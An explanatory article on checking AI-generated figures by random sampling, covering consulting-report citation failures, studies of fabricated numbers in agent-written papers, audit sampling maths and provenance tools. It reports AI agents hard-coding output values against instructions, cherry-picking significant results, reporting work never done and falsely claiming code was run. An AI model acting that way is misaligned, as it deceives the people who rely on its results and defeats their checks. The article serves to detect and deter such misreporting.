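# Random spot checks of AI-generated figures

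## Why reviewers check only a sample, and what a sample can show

In a random spot check of AI-generated figures, a reviewer picks some of the numbers in an AI-written document at random, compares each with its source or recomputes it, and uses the results to judge the numbers that nobody checked. A *figure* here means a number together with what it is said to measure, such as "China had 3.58 million public charging points in 2024." Financial auditors and factory inspectors used samples long before language models existed. AI has made the method useful to many more people, because a model can write thousands of figures in the time a reviewer needs to verify a handful.

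### The consulting reports

In October 2025 KPMG, one of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. It described how companies and public bodies in many countries were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells detectors for AI-written text and invented references, checked all 45 of the report's citations. According to its *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five pointed accurately to a real source, 28 had altered titles or partly invented details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims KPMG cited them for. Twelve supported the claim, seven supported part of it, and 14 did not support it. For example, KPMG's evidence for AI agents at a Japanese railway was a 2019 press release that never mentions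 AI.

Some organisations in the case studies objected too. UBS called KPMG's account of the bank "factually incorrect" and Transport for London called its entry "misleading", according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) says that Swiss Federal Railways and the UK's National Health Service also disputed KPMG's claims about them, and that KPMG withdrew the report. The errors look like a language model's, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

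Most of KPMG's errors were bad citations or false descriptions of what an organisation did, and few were figures. But GPTZero found user numbers for the health company Doctolib that seemed to date from 2022. It also questioned a statement that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, because KPMG's own survey, published the same month, gave 71% for what looks like the same question. GPTZero acknowledges that there may be an innocent explanation.

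PwC's case has more wrong numbers. A further instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. One said China had 13 million public charging points for electric cars and cited the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose report gives 3.58 million. The IEA does give a figure of 13 million, but for electric cars sold in China. A percentage about American owners of electric cars appears in neither of the two sources PwC cited for it. GPTZero judged four citations across the reports to be fake. PwC also wrote three times that human error causes 90% of road accidents, citing a different study each of the first two times and nothing the third. GPTZero's analyst accepted that the data behind that number are not fake, according to TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*. PwC said it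 was updating "a limited number of supporting citations".

The known errors in two Deloitte reports were citations and a quotation. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 526-page health workforce plan for a Canadian province that cited non-existent papers, some attributed to real researchers. Another Deloitte report, for the Australian government, cited non-existent papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and the firm paid back part of its fee. Deloitte stood by its findings in both cases. That defence is hard for outsiders to assess, because the Canadian report drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from some of the invented papers, and a number based on a non-existent paper has no visible support even if it is right.

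EY Canada's recalled report on loyalty schemes contradicted itself in a way a reader could notice without checking any source. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* points out that the summary valued the whole loyalty points market at over US$200bn, with 30% to 50% of it unused, while later pages valued the unused points alone at over US$200bn.

### How often AI-written research contains unsupported numbers

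These cases show that such errors get published, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI-written reports in general contain them, because GPTZero searched specifically for documents with suspicious references. Three research groups have studied the problem more systematically, all in AI-written science.

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. The agents chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Two team members then compared every paper with its code, logs and result files. They counted a mismatch when a reported number differed from the output files or when the text described a setting or component that the code lacked.

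| Agent (model) | Papers with a mismatch | Papers with a fake reference |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% |

These are shares of papers, so a paper with one bad number among a hundred counts the same as a paper with fifty bad ones, and a paper in the middle column may contain no wrong numbers. The quality of the writing was little help in spotting these problems. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 it gave to human submissions at a leading machine learning conference.

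*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, reports figures for individual claims. Their system, FabScore, uses a coding agent to extract each numerical result from a paper, look for conflicts with the accompanying code and logs, and rerun the code if reading it is not enough to decide. It extracted 6,978 claims, including some chart labels, from 144 AI-written papers. It verified half of them, labelled 21.2% as fabricated, and could not settle 28.8%.

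That last number includes any conflict between a paper and its code or results, all of which Chen and colleagues call "fabrication". By far the largest group, 16.8% of all claims, came from experiments that the code did not carry out as the paper described. Some of those had invented values instead of a measurement, and others had a wrong formula. Only 3.0% of claims were numbers that conflicted with the results. Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that FabScore flagged in a random subset of 30 papers, so its flags are reliable, but nobody measured how many fabrications it missed.

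FabScore flagged 53.6% of claims in papers from MLR-Agent, a research system from 2025, but only 0.4% in papers from FARS, a newer system. Even so, 10% of the FARS papers contained at least one fabricated claim. Chen and colleagues also looked at AI-written submissions to a 2025 conference with AI reviewers. The reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found, mostly by spotting contradictions within the text.

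*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave six agent set-ups 30 published physics papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the results, with three attempts at each paper. The best set-up scored 34% overall, and none fully reproduced any paper. In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code that crashed or ran too slowly, then filled the required output files with fixed values or hand-fitted curves, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The files had the right format, so a reader who saw only the files would have had trouble telling that the figures were invented. In one task, the values were wrong by orders of magnitude. The paper doesn't report how often agents did this.

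Newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies, and they may make fewer errors or make them in different places. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes an episode from September 2026 in which Anthropic's Fable 5 model gave a researcher accurate tables from his result files, but also made three unsupported statements about how his paper worked. This is a single anecdote, and there is no other account of it.

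Published error rates range from under 1% of claims to over half, so a reviewer cannot use them to predict how many errors a particular document contains. Some AI-written documents contain no errors and others contain many, and the only way to find out is to check the document itself.

### Four kinds of wrong figure

A *wrong figure* is one that differs from its true or properly sourced value by more than a stated tolerance. A figure can become wrong in four ways. Writers on the subject use "hallucination" and "fabrication" loosely for all four, so it helps to distinguish them.

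An *honest mistake* is a real attempt at a calculation or transcription that went wrong. In one PRBench task, the agent left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform. The code ran without an error message, but the omission shifted a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds.

*Misattribution* means attaching a real value to the wrong experiment, period, metric or entity. The clearest example is PwC's figure of 13 million charging points, which is actually a count of cars.

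*Fabrication*, in the narrow sense, means reporting a value that no source or computation produced. Chen and colleagues found a conference paper that reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its evaluation script started from 0.85 and added random noise.

*Manipulation* means that an AI system, or a person using one, made the figure wrong on purpose. A manipulated figure may look exactly like any of the other three, since only the intention differs. None of the cases above establishes manipulation. Even for the forbidden output files in PRBench, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the agents drifted from their instructions over a long task.

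How a figure went wrong matters because each kind of error evades a different check. A reviewer who only confirms that a number appears somewhere in the source will miss a misattributed value. Asking for the source is enough to expose a fabricated one. An honest coding mistake can spoil every figure the code produced, so finding one wrong figure often leads to more. Someone who manipulates figures can put the false ones where they expect nobody to look.

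### What a random sample supports

Suppose an AI system has written a report with 10,000 figures, 50 from each of 200 scripts (short programs). Fifty of the 10,000 are headline figures, the ones in the summary that readers will act on. If one check takes ten minutes, checking every figure takes about 1,670 hours, most of a working year for one person. The reviewer has 50 hours, enough for 300 checks.

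People who study false claims professionally can't check everything either. Chen and colleagues had their experts examine only the claims FabScore flagged, because finding every fabrication by hand would have taken too much work. GPTZero did not try to verify every claim in KPMG's report.

The complete list of 10,000 figures is the *population*. The share that is wrong is the *error rate*, which the reviewer does not know. A *random sample* is a set of figures chosen by chance, with every figure having a known, non-zero probability of selection. In the simplest version, every figure has the same probability, here 300 in 10,000, or 3%.

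Suppose the reviewer draws 300 figures this way, checks them and finds no errors. If 5% of the report's figures were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be less than one in a million, so the reviewer can rule that out. If 1% were wrong, the chance would be just under 5%. Lower error rates produce clean samples more often, so the reviewer cannot rule them out. If ten of the report's 10,000 figures were wrong, for example, the chance of a clean sample would be about 74%. The highest error rate that the reviewer cannot rule out is the *upper bound*. At the usual 95% confidence it is about 1% here, so as many as 100 of the 10,000 figures could be wrong.

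A sample that contains errors also gives an estimate of the error rate. Three wrong figures in 300 suggest a rate of 1%, but the upper bound is more than twice that. All of these calculations are valid only if the reviewer recognises every wrong figure in the sample.

Reviewers can draw conclusions about the unchecked figures because they choose which figures to check at random. If a report has many wrong figures, nearly every random sample of this size will include some of them, whether the errors are scattered evenly or come from four bad scripts, and whether or not they look suspicious.

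A hand-picked sample does not show how common errors are in the rest. An experienced reviewer might check the 300 oddest-looking figures out of 10,000 and find 40 wrong. Those errors are real, but the other 9,700 figures looked more ordinary and may be much more accurate. Finding none would be no more conclusive, since the charging-point error looked like any other statistic with a footnote. GPTZero picked three claims from each of three PwC reports, and all nine lacked support in the cited source, but that does not show that every claim in those reports did.

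*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a search of stored model answers for phrases claiming that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers, and experts confirmed that in ten of them no such run had taken place. The search could miss cases that used other wording, so the paper presents the ten as proof that models make such false claims and does not estimate how often.

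### Four purposes of a spot check

Reviewers check samples for different reasons, and the reason affects which 300 figures they should choose.

One purpose of a spot check is to estimate the error rate, for instance to compare two AI systems or to tell readers how far to trust a report. A random sample of all the figures does this well, but it includes few of the headline figures. If each figure has a 3% chance of selection, the sample will contain only one or two of the 50 headline figures on average.

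A second purpose of sampling is to decide whether to accept or reject a batch of work. Before looking at the results, the reviewer has to set a *tolerable error rate*, the highest at which the output is still usable. This decision may need much less precision than an estimate does. If 40 of the first 100 randomly chosen figures are wrong, the reviewer would reject the batch whether the true rate is 35% or 45%.

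Reviewers may instead want to find and fix errors, and random selection is a poor way to do that. If 1% of the 10,000 figures are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of the errors, and correcting them leaves about 97 in the report. Reviewers with this aim do better to check the headline figures and any that look doubtful, though they then can't use the results to estimate how many of the unchecked figures are wrong.

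The last purpose is to deter manipulation. If someone plants one false figure among 10,000, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. If they plant 50, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 78%. This risk deters people only if they know that checks happen, can't predict which figures the reviewer will pick, and have something to lose. If a reviewer always checks the same 50 headline figures, a manipulator who knows this can falsify any of the other 9,950 without the check catching it.

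One sample can serve several of these purposes, though rarely all equally well. The reviewer could check all 50 headline figures, which covers every number in the summary, and use the other 250 checks on a random sample of the rest. If that sample has no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for the 9,950 ordinary figures is about 1.2%, slightly higher than the 1% that 300 random checks would have given.

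## Listing the figures and deciding what counts as an error

Suppose the example report, with its 10,000 figures from 200 scripts, is an AI agent's comparison of electric-car charging in 200 cities, requested by a transport ministry. Each script covers one city and puts its 50 figures in five tables of ten. Fifty of the cities have applied for grants to build chargers. For each of these, the summary gives the number of electric cars per public charging point, and the city gets a grant if that number is above 22. These 50 numbers are the headline figures.

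*Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, has auditors define a deviation, the population and a single item, and check that the list of items is complete, before they draw a sample. A reviewer who makes these decisions after seeing the results may unintentionally choose a definition that excludes an awkward error.

### Building the list

A program can extract most of the figures, as FabScore did for AI-written papers. Tables are the easiest, since every number has a row and column heading. Running text is harder because the program has to recognize figures written in words, such as "one car in five" and "twice as many chargers", and skip page numbers and version numbers. For a chart, the reviewer should ask for the data file behind it, because the height of a bar gives only a rough value.

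Each entry in the list records the number, its unit, what it measures, the place and period it covers, the script that produced it, and everywhere it appears in the report. A figure that appears five times gets one entry, because with five it would be five times as likely to enter the sample, and one mistake would count as five errors. A program can compare all the copies, and if two disagree, at least one is wrong. Ratios, growth rates and other derived figures get their own entries, with a note of their inputs, because readers use them directly.

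A figure missing from the list cannot be selected, so the sample supports no conclusion about it. To test the list, the reviewer can pick 20 pages at random, mark every figure on them by hand and check that each one is on the list.

The reviewer then freezes the version by saving a copy of the report, data, code and logs that nobody can change. An agent can quickly regenerate a whole report, perhaps with different numbers. If it corrects a table halfway through the check, the results no longer describe the current report. The frozen files should also be enough to produce the report again. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five AI-written research drafts that a reviewer re-ran from the saved code. The reported numbers came out the same every time, and one regenerated paper matched the original byte for byte.

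### One mistake can make many figures wrong

Suppose the script for one city reads last year's count of electric cars, 20,000, when this year's is 25,000. Here are eight of its 50 figures:

| Figure | Reported | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | **20,000** | 25,000 |
| All cars | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Residents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Public charging points | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Electric share of all cars | **4%** | 5% |
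| Electric cars per 1,000 residents | **20** | 25 |
| Electric cars per charging point | **20** | 25 |
| Charging points per 100,000 residents | 100 | 100 |

The agent made one mistake, and four of the eight figures are wrong. One of them is a headline figure, the number of cars per charging point. The report gives 20, which misses the grant threshold of 22, but the correct value is 25, which would qualify the city. A reviewer who checks the ratio by dividing the report's own 20,000 cars by its 1,000 charging points will get 20 and pass it. To catch the error, the reviewer has to trace both inputs back to their source.

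Because errors cluster like this, the error rate depends on what the reviewer counts. Suppose 100 of the report's 10,000 figures are wrong. Four scripts might each have produced 25 of them, spread over three tables, or 100 scripts might each have produced one.

| Unit | Errors from four scripts | Errors spread over 100 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |
| Table | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
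| Script | 4 of 200 (2%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

All six percentages are correct, so an error rate means little unless the reviewer states the unit being counted. The FARS papers had a very low error rate when counted by claim and a much higher one when counted by paper. For the example report, the unit is the figure because the ministry will use the figures one at a time. The reviewer should still note which script produced each wrong figure, because fixing that script may correct many others. Some reviewers save time by sampling whole scripts instead of individual figures, which changes the calculations.

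### Results that the report leaves out

A list of reported figures can't include a result that the agent obtained but didn't report. Auditors have the same difficulty with unrecorded debts and sales. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. The remedy is to sample from a source where the omitted items would appear. An auditor can look for unrecorded debts by taking payments made after the end of the accounting period and checking whether the company had recorded the debts being paid. The search for unrecorded sales can start from shipping documents.

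The most common worry about AI-written work is that the agent ran many analyses and reported the best. Suppose an agent trains a forecasting model 20 times, changing only the random starting point, and gets an average accuracy of 70% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the 20 runs will typically score about 74%. If the agent reports 74%, a reviewer who looks up that run will find the same number, and can discover the problem only by looking at the other 19 runs.

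In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, such as earnings and health after six or 12 months. The programme had no true effect on any outcome. They asked an agent running GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding", and in 97 of 99 trials it reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would produce no more than 5% of the time. If the 18 outcomes were independent, at least one would look significant in about 60% of trials, and the agent could also choose which participants to include and which other variables to adjust for. Across the four agents they tested, the share of significant findings ranged from 54% to 98%.

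The calculations were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agent's programs on new data that contained no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant, about what chance would produce. A reviewer who recomputed the reported figures would therefore have found nothing wrong.

This kind of selection can be visible in the agent's logs. In a separate test on real survey data, the same model tried six measures of support for welfare programmes and reported one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". It called this comparison a "breadth check" in its log. Gunsilius and colleagues re-ran the agent 1,000 times on random subsets of the countries in the survey. It was about 2.4 times as likely to choose the same analysis when the result looked at least as strong as the original. Correcting for this raised the p-value, the probability of so strong a result by chance, from 0.012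 to 0.030, so the finding was weaker than reported but still significant.

Reviewers find such problems more easily when they have the logs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two automated research systems that chose which experiments to report partly by their scores on the final test data. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers identified this and related flaws with 51% accuracy, about the same as chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

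The five drafts in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* had reproducible numbers too, but one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. In another draft, control tests with scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data. The abstract presented the improvement anyway, ignoring a rule the agent had written before it saw the results. After the review, the agents added the missing conditions to the first of these drafts and changed the main result of the other to say that the improvement "was not established".

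Agents don't always select results in their own favour. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two AI-written papers in which reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them for negative results. Seven of 11 people surveyed had expected cherry-picking. Other kinds of misreporting may also be more common than omission. *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on open scientific problems. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that most of the 114 integrity failures in that test involved work the agent never did or numbers that contradicted its records. Checking a sample of reported figures can catch many of these failures.

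For the example report, the reviewer needs a second, smaller check that starts from the records. Suppose the log lists 240 completed runs and the report uses 200. A program can list the other 40. The reviewer might find that 28 were early runs with a bug that the agent later fixed, which is a good reason to omit them. The other 12 might have counted chargers in private car parks, and the agent dropped them because they made the cities look better supplied. The report should have disclosed that. If there are too many unused runs to read, the reviewer can take a random sample and check whether the report includes each result or explains its absence. The reviewer can check the source data in the same way, by drawing 20 cities from the national register and seeing whether the report covers them.

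A plan written before the work began is also a good starting point, because it lists results the report should contain. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists problems to look for, including reporting only the best of many metrics, excluding runs after the fact, and omitting conditions because they did not support the hypothesis. The rules in *Into the Unknown* let an agent add finer steps to a planned series of simulations, but not remove steps to hide unfavourable results.

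All of this depends on a complete log. An agent that can edit its own log can delete a run, so the system that executes the code should write the log. Omitted results need a separate count because they are not in the population being sampled and so cannot enter the error rate.

### Deciding what counts as wrong

The reviewer compares each number with the correct value for whatever the report claims it measures. These are sample rulings:

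| Source | Report | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.58 million charging points | 3.6 million charging points | Correct, rounded |
| 3.58 million charging points | 3.5 million charging points | Wrong, too far off for rounding |
| 150-kilowatt charger | 150-megawatt charger | Wrong unit |
| Electric share rose from 4% to 5% | Share "rose by 1%" | Wrong unit: it rose by one percentage point, or 25% |
| 20,000 cars last year, 25,000 this year | 20,000 cars this year | Wrong period |
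| 13 million electric cars sold | 13 million charging points | Right value, wrong description |

A sensible rounding tolerance is half a unit of the last digit printed, so "3.6 million" covers anything from 3.55 to 3.65 million. If a calculation gives slightly different answers each time because it uses random numbers, the reviewer can run the code several times and base the tolerance on the spread. If a script reads data for the wrong year but the two years' values agree within the tolerance, the figure is not wrong. The reviewer should still record the fault, because other figures from that script may be wrong.

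Definitions that seem obvious can confuse people. One question in the *Into the Unknown* checklist asked whether a laser simulation reported all its "seeds", meaning the starting values for its random numbers. The question needed a note explaining that it did not mean seed lasers. To find such ambiguities, two reviewers can separately judge the same 20 figures from outside the sample and compare their answers.

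The reviewer also has to decide how to count a figure that nobody can verify. FabScore's fabrication rate would more than double, to 50%, if the claims it could not settle were counted as wrong. When auditors test whether a company followed its own procedures, the PCAOB ordinarily has them count any item they cannot check as a deviation. When they test amounts of money, they first ask whether treating the unchecked items as misstated would change their conclusion. If it would, they should consider looking for other evidence. The rule for procedures is stricter and suits AI-written reports better, because otherwise an agent would do better in the check by giving no source than by giving a bad one.

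### Deciding how much error is acceptable

The PCAOB suggests, as examples, a tolerable rate of 5% or less when an auditor relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more when other tests support it. If the tolerable rate is 5% and a sample of 60 items has no deviations, the auditor may accept the result, because a sample of that size would have no deviations less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 5%.

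Those percentages apply to lapses in a company's procedures, such as a payment with no recorded approval, and the payment itself may still be correct. A reviewer of AI-generated figures counts actual errors, so a lower limit makes sense. For the example report, suppose the ministry sets a tolerable error rate of 2%, or 200 wrong figures in 10,000.

An error rate doesn't reflect the size of errors, so a population figure that is off by 1% counts the same as one that is off by a factor of ten. Auditors therefore also set a monetary limit called the *tolerable misstatement*. This is the largest error an account can contain, combined with errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements materially wrong. If they sample only part of an account, they usually set a lower limit for that part to leave room for errors in the rest.

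The ministry can set a similar limit for the headline figures. It might allow no figure to be off by more than 5%, and no error of any size that puts a city on the wrong side of the grant threshold. If the report gives a city 21.8 cars per charging point and the true value is 22.3, the error is only about 2%, but the city loses its grant. Auditors examine every item that could exceed the limit on its own. In an example from the AICPA guide, a company bought $2 million of equipment and other fixed assets, $1.6 million of it in five purchases and the rest in 400 small ones. The auditor might check all five large purchases and consider a sample of the others. By the same logic, the reviewer would check all 50 headline figures.

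Even with clear limits, a sample can lead to the wrong decision. *Incorrect acceptance* means passing work that has too many errors, and *incorrect rejection* means failing work that is good enough. Suppose the reviewer draws 300 figures at random and accepts the report only if at most two are wrong. If the true error rate is 3%, the chance of accepting the report is below 1%. If the true rate is 1%, well within the limit, the reviewer will reject it about 58% of the time. This rule protects the ministry but creates extra work. The PCAOB treats incorrect acceptance as the more serious mistake, because after an incorrect rejection, further checks would ordinarily lead the auditor to the right answer.

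Both mistakes can result from *sampling risk*, the chance that the sample differs from the population. This risk shrinks as the sample grows. The PCAOB uses *nonsampling risk* for everything else that can go wrong, such as choosing a check that cannot find the error or failing to recognise an error on the page. An amendment to this part of the standard, included in the PCAOB's *Quality Control Standard (QC 1000)* (2024) package and effective 15 December 2026, removes a reference to a standard that the PCAOB is withdrawing but leaves the concepts unchanged.

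A larger sample does not reduce nonsampling risk. If the reviewer checked all 10,000 figures in the example report but recalculated each ratio only from the numbers in the tables, the ratio for the city with 20 cars per charging point would still pass.

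## Requiring a source for every figure

The reviewer of the example report could quickly catch the wrong ratio of 20 cars per charging point if the agent had recorded where it got the number of cars. A *provenance record* links a figure to the source, data and computation that produced it. Without one, the reviewer has to search for the source, and ten minutes per figure may not be enough. It is best to ask for these records before the agent starts work, because it can be difficult to work out afterwards which file or run a number came from.

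### What the record should contain

Here is a record for that city's ratio:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Figure | 20 electric cars per public charging point, city 37, end of 2025 |
| Inputs | 20,000 electric cars; 1,000 public charging points |
| Source and location | Vehicle register, row 37, column "2024"; charger register, row 37, column "2025" |
| Data version | Files downloaded on 3 March 2026, with a hash of each |
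| Code | Script for city 37, version 6, line 212 |
| Run | Run 188, 9 March 2026 |
| Transformation | Cars divided by charging points |
| Rounding | Nearest whole number |

The reviewer can see the mistake in the third row without running any code. The script divided the number of cars in 2024 by the number of charging points in 2025.

The data version matters because statistical agencies revise their numbers, so a figure that was right in March may not match the register in June. A *hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets the reviewer confirm that they have the file the agent used. The run identifier separates this result from others the agent got with different settings. Rounding matters near the grant threshold, where a ratio of 22.3 qualifies the city but the printed figure of 22 does not.

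*Paper Pilot* (2026), a design for a system that helps scientists write papers, adds the random seed, the software environment, the logs and the output files. It also separates evidence found in the literature from evidence the project produced. A citation can support a background statement, such as the number of charging points in China, but a result that the agent calculated needs a link to the data and code.

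Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose storing each claim as its own record, with its evidence, the exact value read from that evidence and the result of any check. In their example, an agent's draft says a new method raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, which is more than the agent's log supports. A program extracts the claim from the draft, follows the link to the right row of the results, compares the two values and marks the claim "unsupported". A reviewer can then list all unsupported claims without reading the agent's whole log. If the agent corrects the claim, the old version and its verdict stay on record. Yin and colleagues have not tested this proposal.

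### Four ways to attach a source to a number

The simplest method is to link each number in the text to a table cell. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had language models write the name of a data field wherever a number belonged, and a program then filled in the value. In summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of these references pointed to the right field. When links were instead added afterwards, by searching the text for each value in the data, only 35% to 46% were right, because the same value often appears in several fields.

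They also tested whether links help people find errors. Sixty participants checked game summaries, some of which contained a number from the wrong field that was close to the correct one. With links, participants took 20% less time on average, but they were no more likely to spot an error. If the time saving carried over to the example report, 50 hours would cover 375 checks instead of 300. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may produce better text and links, but that would not necessarily make readers better at noticing errors.

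A link can also lead to the calculation behind a figure. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes a system in which a reader can trace a number from the text to a table, then to an output file, then to the lines of code that produced it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had rules since 2009 requiring companies to file financial statements in XBRL, a format that gives each number a machine-readable tag for what it measures, the company, the period and the unit. A newer version, Inline XBRL, puts the tags inside the document that people read. According to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), 43 of the 55 types of filing it covers require some machine-readable data. SEC staff also cite studies in which language models made fewer errors with structured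 data than with ordinary web pages.

The labels can be wrong too. The law firm Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks* lists wrong dates, wrong units and wrong scales, such as entering $1,000,000 as 1,000 without indicating thousands. Automated checks catch some of these errors, and XBRL US's *Approximate Public Exposure Periods for DQC Rules and Guidance* invites comments from 1 December 2026 on eight new checks. But even a correct XBRL label doesn't show how the company calculated a number, only what the number means.

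*PROV-DM* (2013), a general model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, describes that history in terms of *entities* (such as a data file or a figure), *activities* (such as running a script) and *agents* (the people or software responsible). For city 37, the run used both registers and generated the ratio, which derives from the two counts. W3C warns that using something does not mean the result derives from it, since a painter may mix a paint and never put it on the canvas. A list of every file a script opened therefore doesn't show which ones determined a particular figure.

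The fourth method lets software check a number before a reader sees it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes such a system, designed at the World Bank. Each value from the database comes with an identifier, which the model must attach whenever it writes the number. The software that displays the answer looks up the original value and adds a check mark only if the model's number matches it under a stated rule, such as an exact match or a match after rounding. According to the World Bank, the rule comes with the data, so the model can't choose a looser one.

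In Solatorio's demonstration, the database listed the Philippines' 2024 economic growth as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the software displayed a warning because the rule required an exact match. Numbers without an identifier get no check mark, and the model can't fake a check mark by typing the symbol. Solatorio proves these properties mathematically but does not measure how reliably models attach the identifiers. The system also can't yet handle ratios and other derived figures, so it would not cover any of the 50 headline figures in the example report.

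PwC's 13 million charging points, which were really electric cars sold in China, show how these methods differ. Suppose a model had copied the number from a table of car sales:

| Method | What the reviewer would find |
|---|---|
| Link to a table cell | The link leads to a column of car sales |
| XBRL | The label identifies car sales if it came from the source, but charging points if somebody chose it to fit the sentence |
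| PROV | The number's history leads back to the car sales table |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | A check mark, because 13 million matches the database |

Proof-Carrying Numbers would pass the figure because it compares only the values. A reader who opened the details behind the check mark could still notice the mismatch. With any of these methods, someone has to compare the source's description with the sentence. *Package {statfidelity}*, a toolset for the statistical language R, automates more of this comparison. It checks the unit, period and place as well as the value, and a good score on the others cannot offset a critical error in one. But it needs the claim in structured form, so a person or program must first work out what the sentence means.

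### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

*Beyond fabrication* examined how often this kind of mismatch occurs in papers by AI agents. Its data came from *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each attempted 15 open scientific problems, producing 135 submissions that each included the agent's code and result files. An AI judge passed only 21 of them on research integrity.

Papers failed 52% of the judge's checks on whether the paper matched the code, 38% of its checks on whether numbers were traceable, and only 1% of its checks for hard-coded values. One paper reported 400 training epochs, or passes through the training data, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeat runs, but the agent had done nine.

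To see what was wrong with the numbers themselves, the researchers labelled 256 of them by hand, from 18 submissions:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but only for something else | 47 |
| Not in the files | 6 |
| Not a result, such as a setting | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were in the agent's files. The researchers had deliberately sampled some kinds of number more heavily than others. After they weighted the results to correct for this, the share was 81%.

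One paper reported a standard deviation from another experiment as its method's error. Another credited its new method with a score that belonged to the baseline model. A third gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the resources needed for a quantum computation, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds one step had taken.

That last match may be a coincidence, since the agent could have invented 1.57 or calculated it without saving the result. Some of the 47 numbers may therefore not be misattributions. Some of the six missing numbers were quoted from earlier papers, so a missing number is not necessarily a fabrication. The 81% comes from a single benchmark, and both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team, though they agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled.

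### Why finding the number in the files is not enough

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each reported number, but in *Beyond fabrication* this search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers because most of them appeared somewhere in the files.

A search will often find a match for an invented number as well. If the files contain 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an invented number with three decimal places, such as 0.417, has about an 86% chance of matching at least one of them. The researchers tested this by adding 7 to the last digit of numbers from the papers, and they found a match for 88% of the altered numbers.

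Their own checker also looks at what each number describes. It uses fixed rules and no AI model:

1. The program extracts every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, along with the nearby words or the table's labels. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit.
2. It lists the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with their labels. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number the agent wrote in its own text is not evidence of a result.
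3. For the *value match*, it finds the entries that round to the reported number, ignoring large blocks of raw data.
4. It gives each match a *context score* for how many words the claim and the entry's label share. The best score must be at least 0.12.
5. It repeats the process with ten *decoy values*, which differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last digit, up or down. If any decoy scores as high as the real number, the checker does not certify the claim.

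The context score is S ÷ √(C × D), where S is the number of words the claim and label share, C is the number of words in the claim, and D is the number of distinct words in the two combined. If a nine-word claim and a four-word label share three words, they have ten distinct words between them, and the score is 3 ÷ √(9 × 10), or about 0.32. Long, generic labels score lower because they add many words that the claim doesn't contain.

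One paper in the study reported that an entropy measurement rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched this figure. The better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a context score of 0.38. None of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scored as high, so the checker certified the number.

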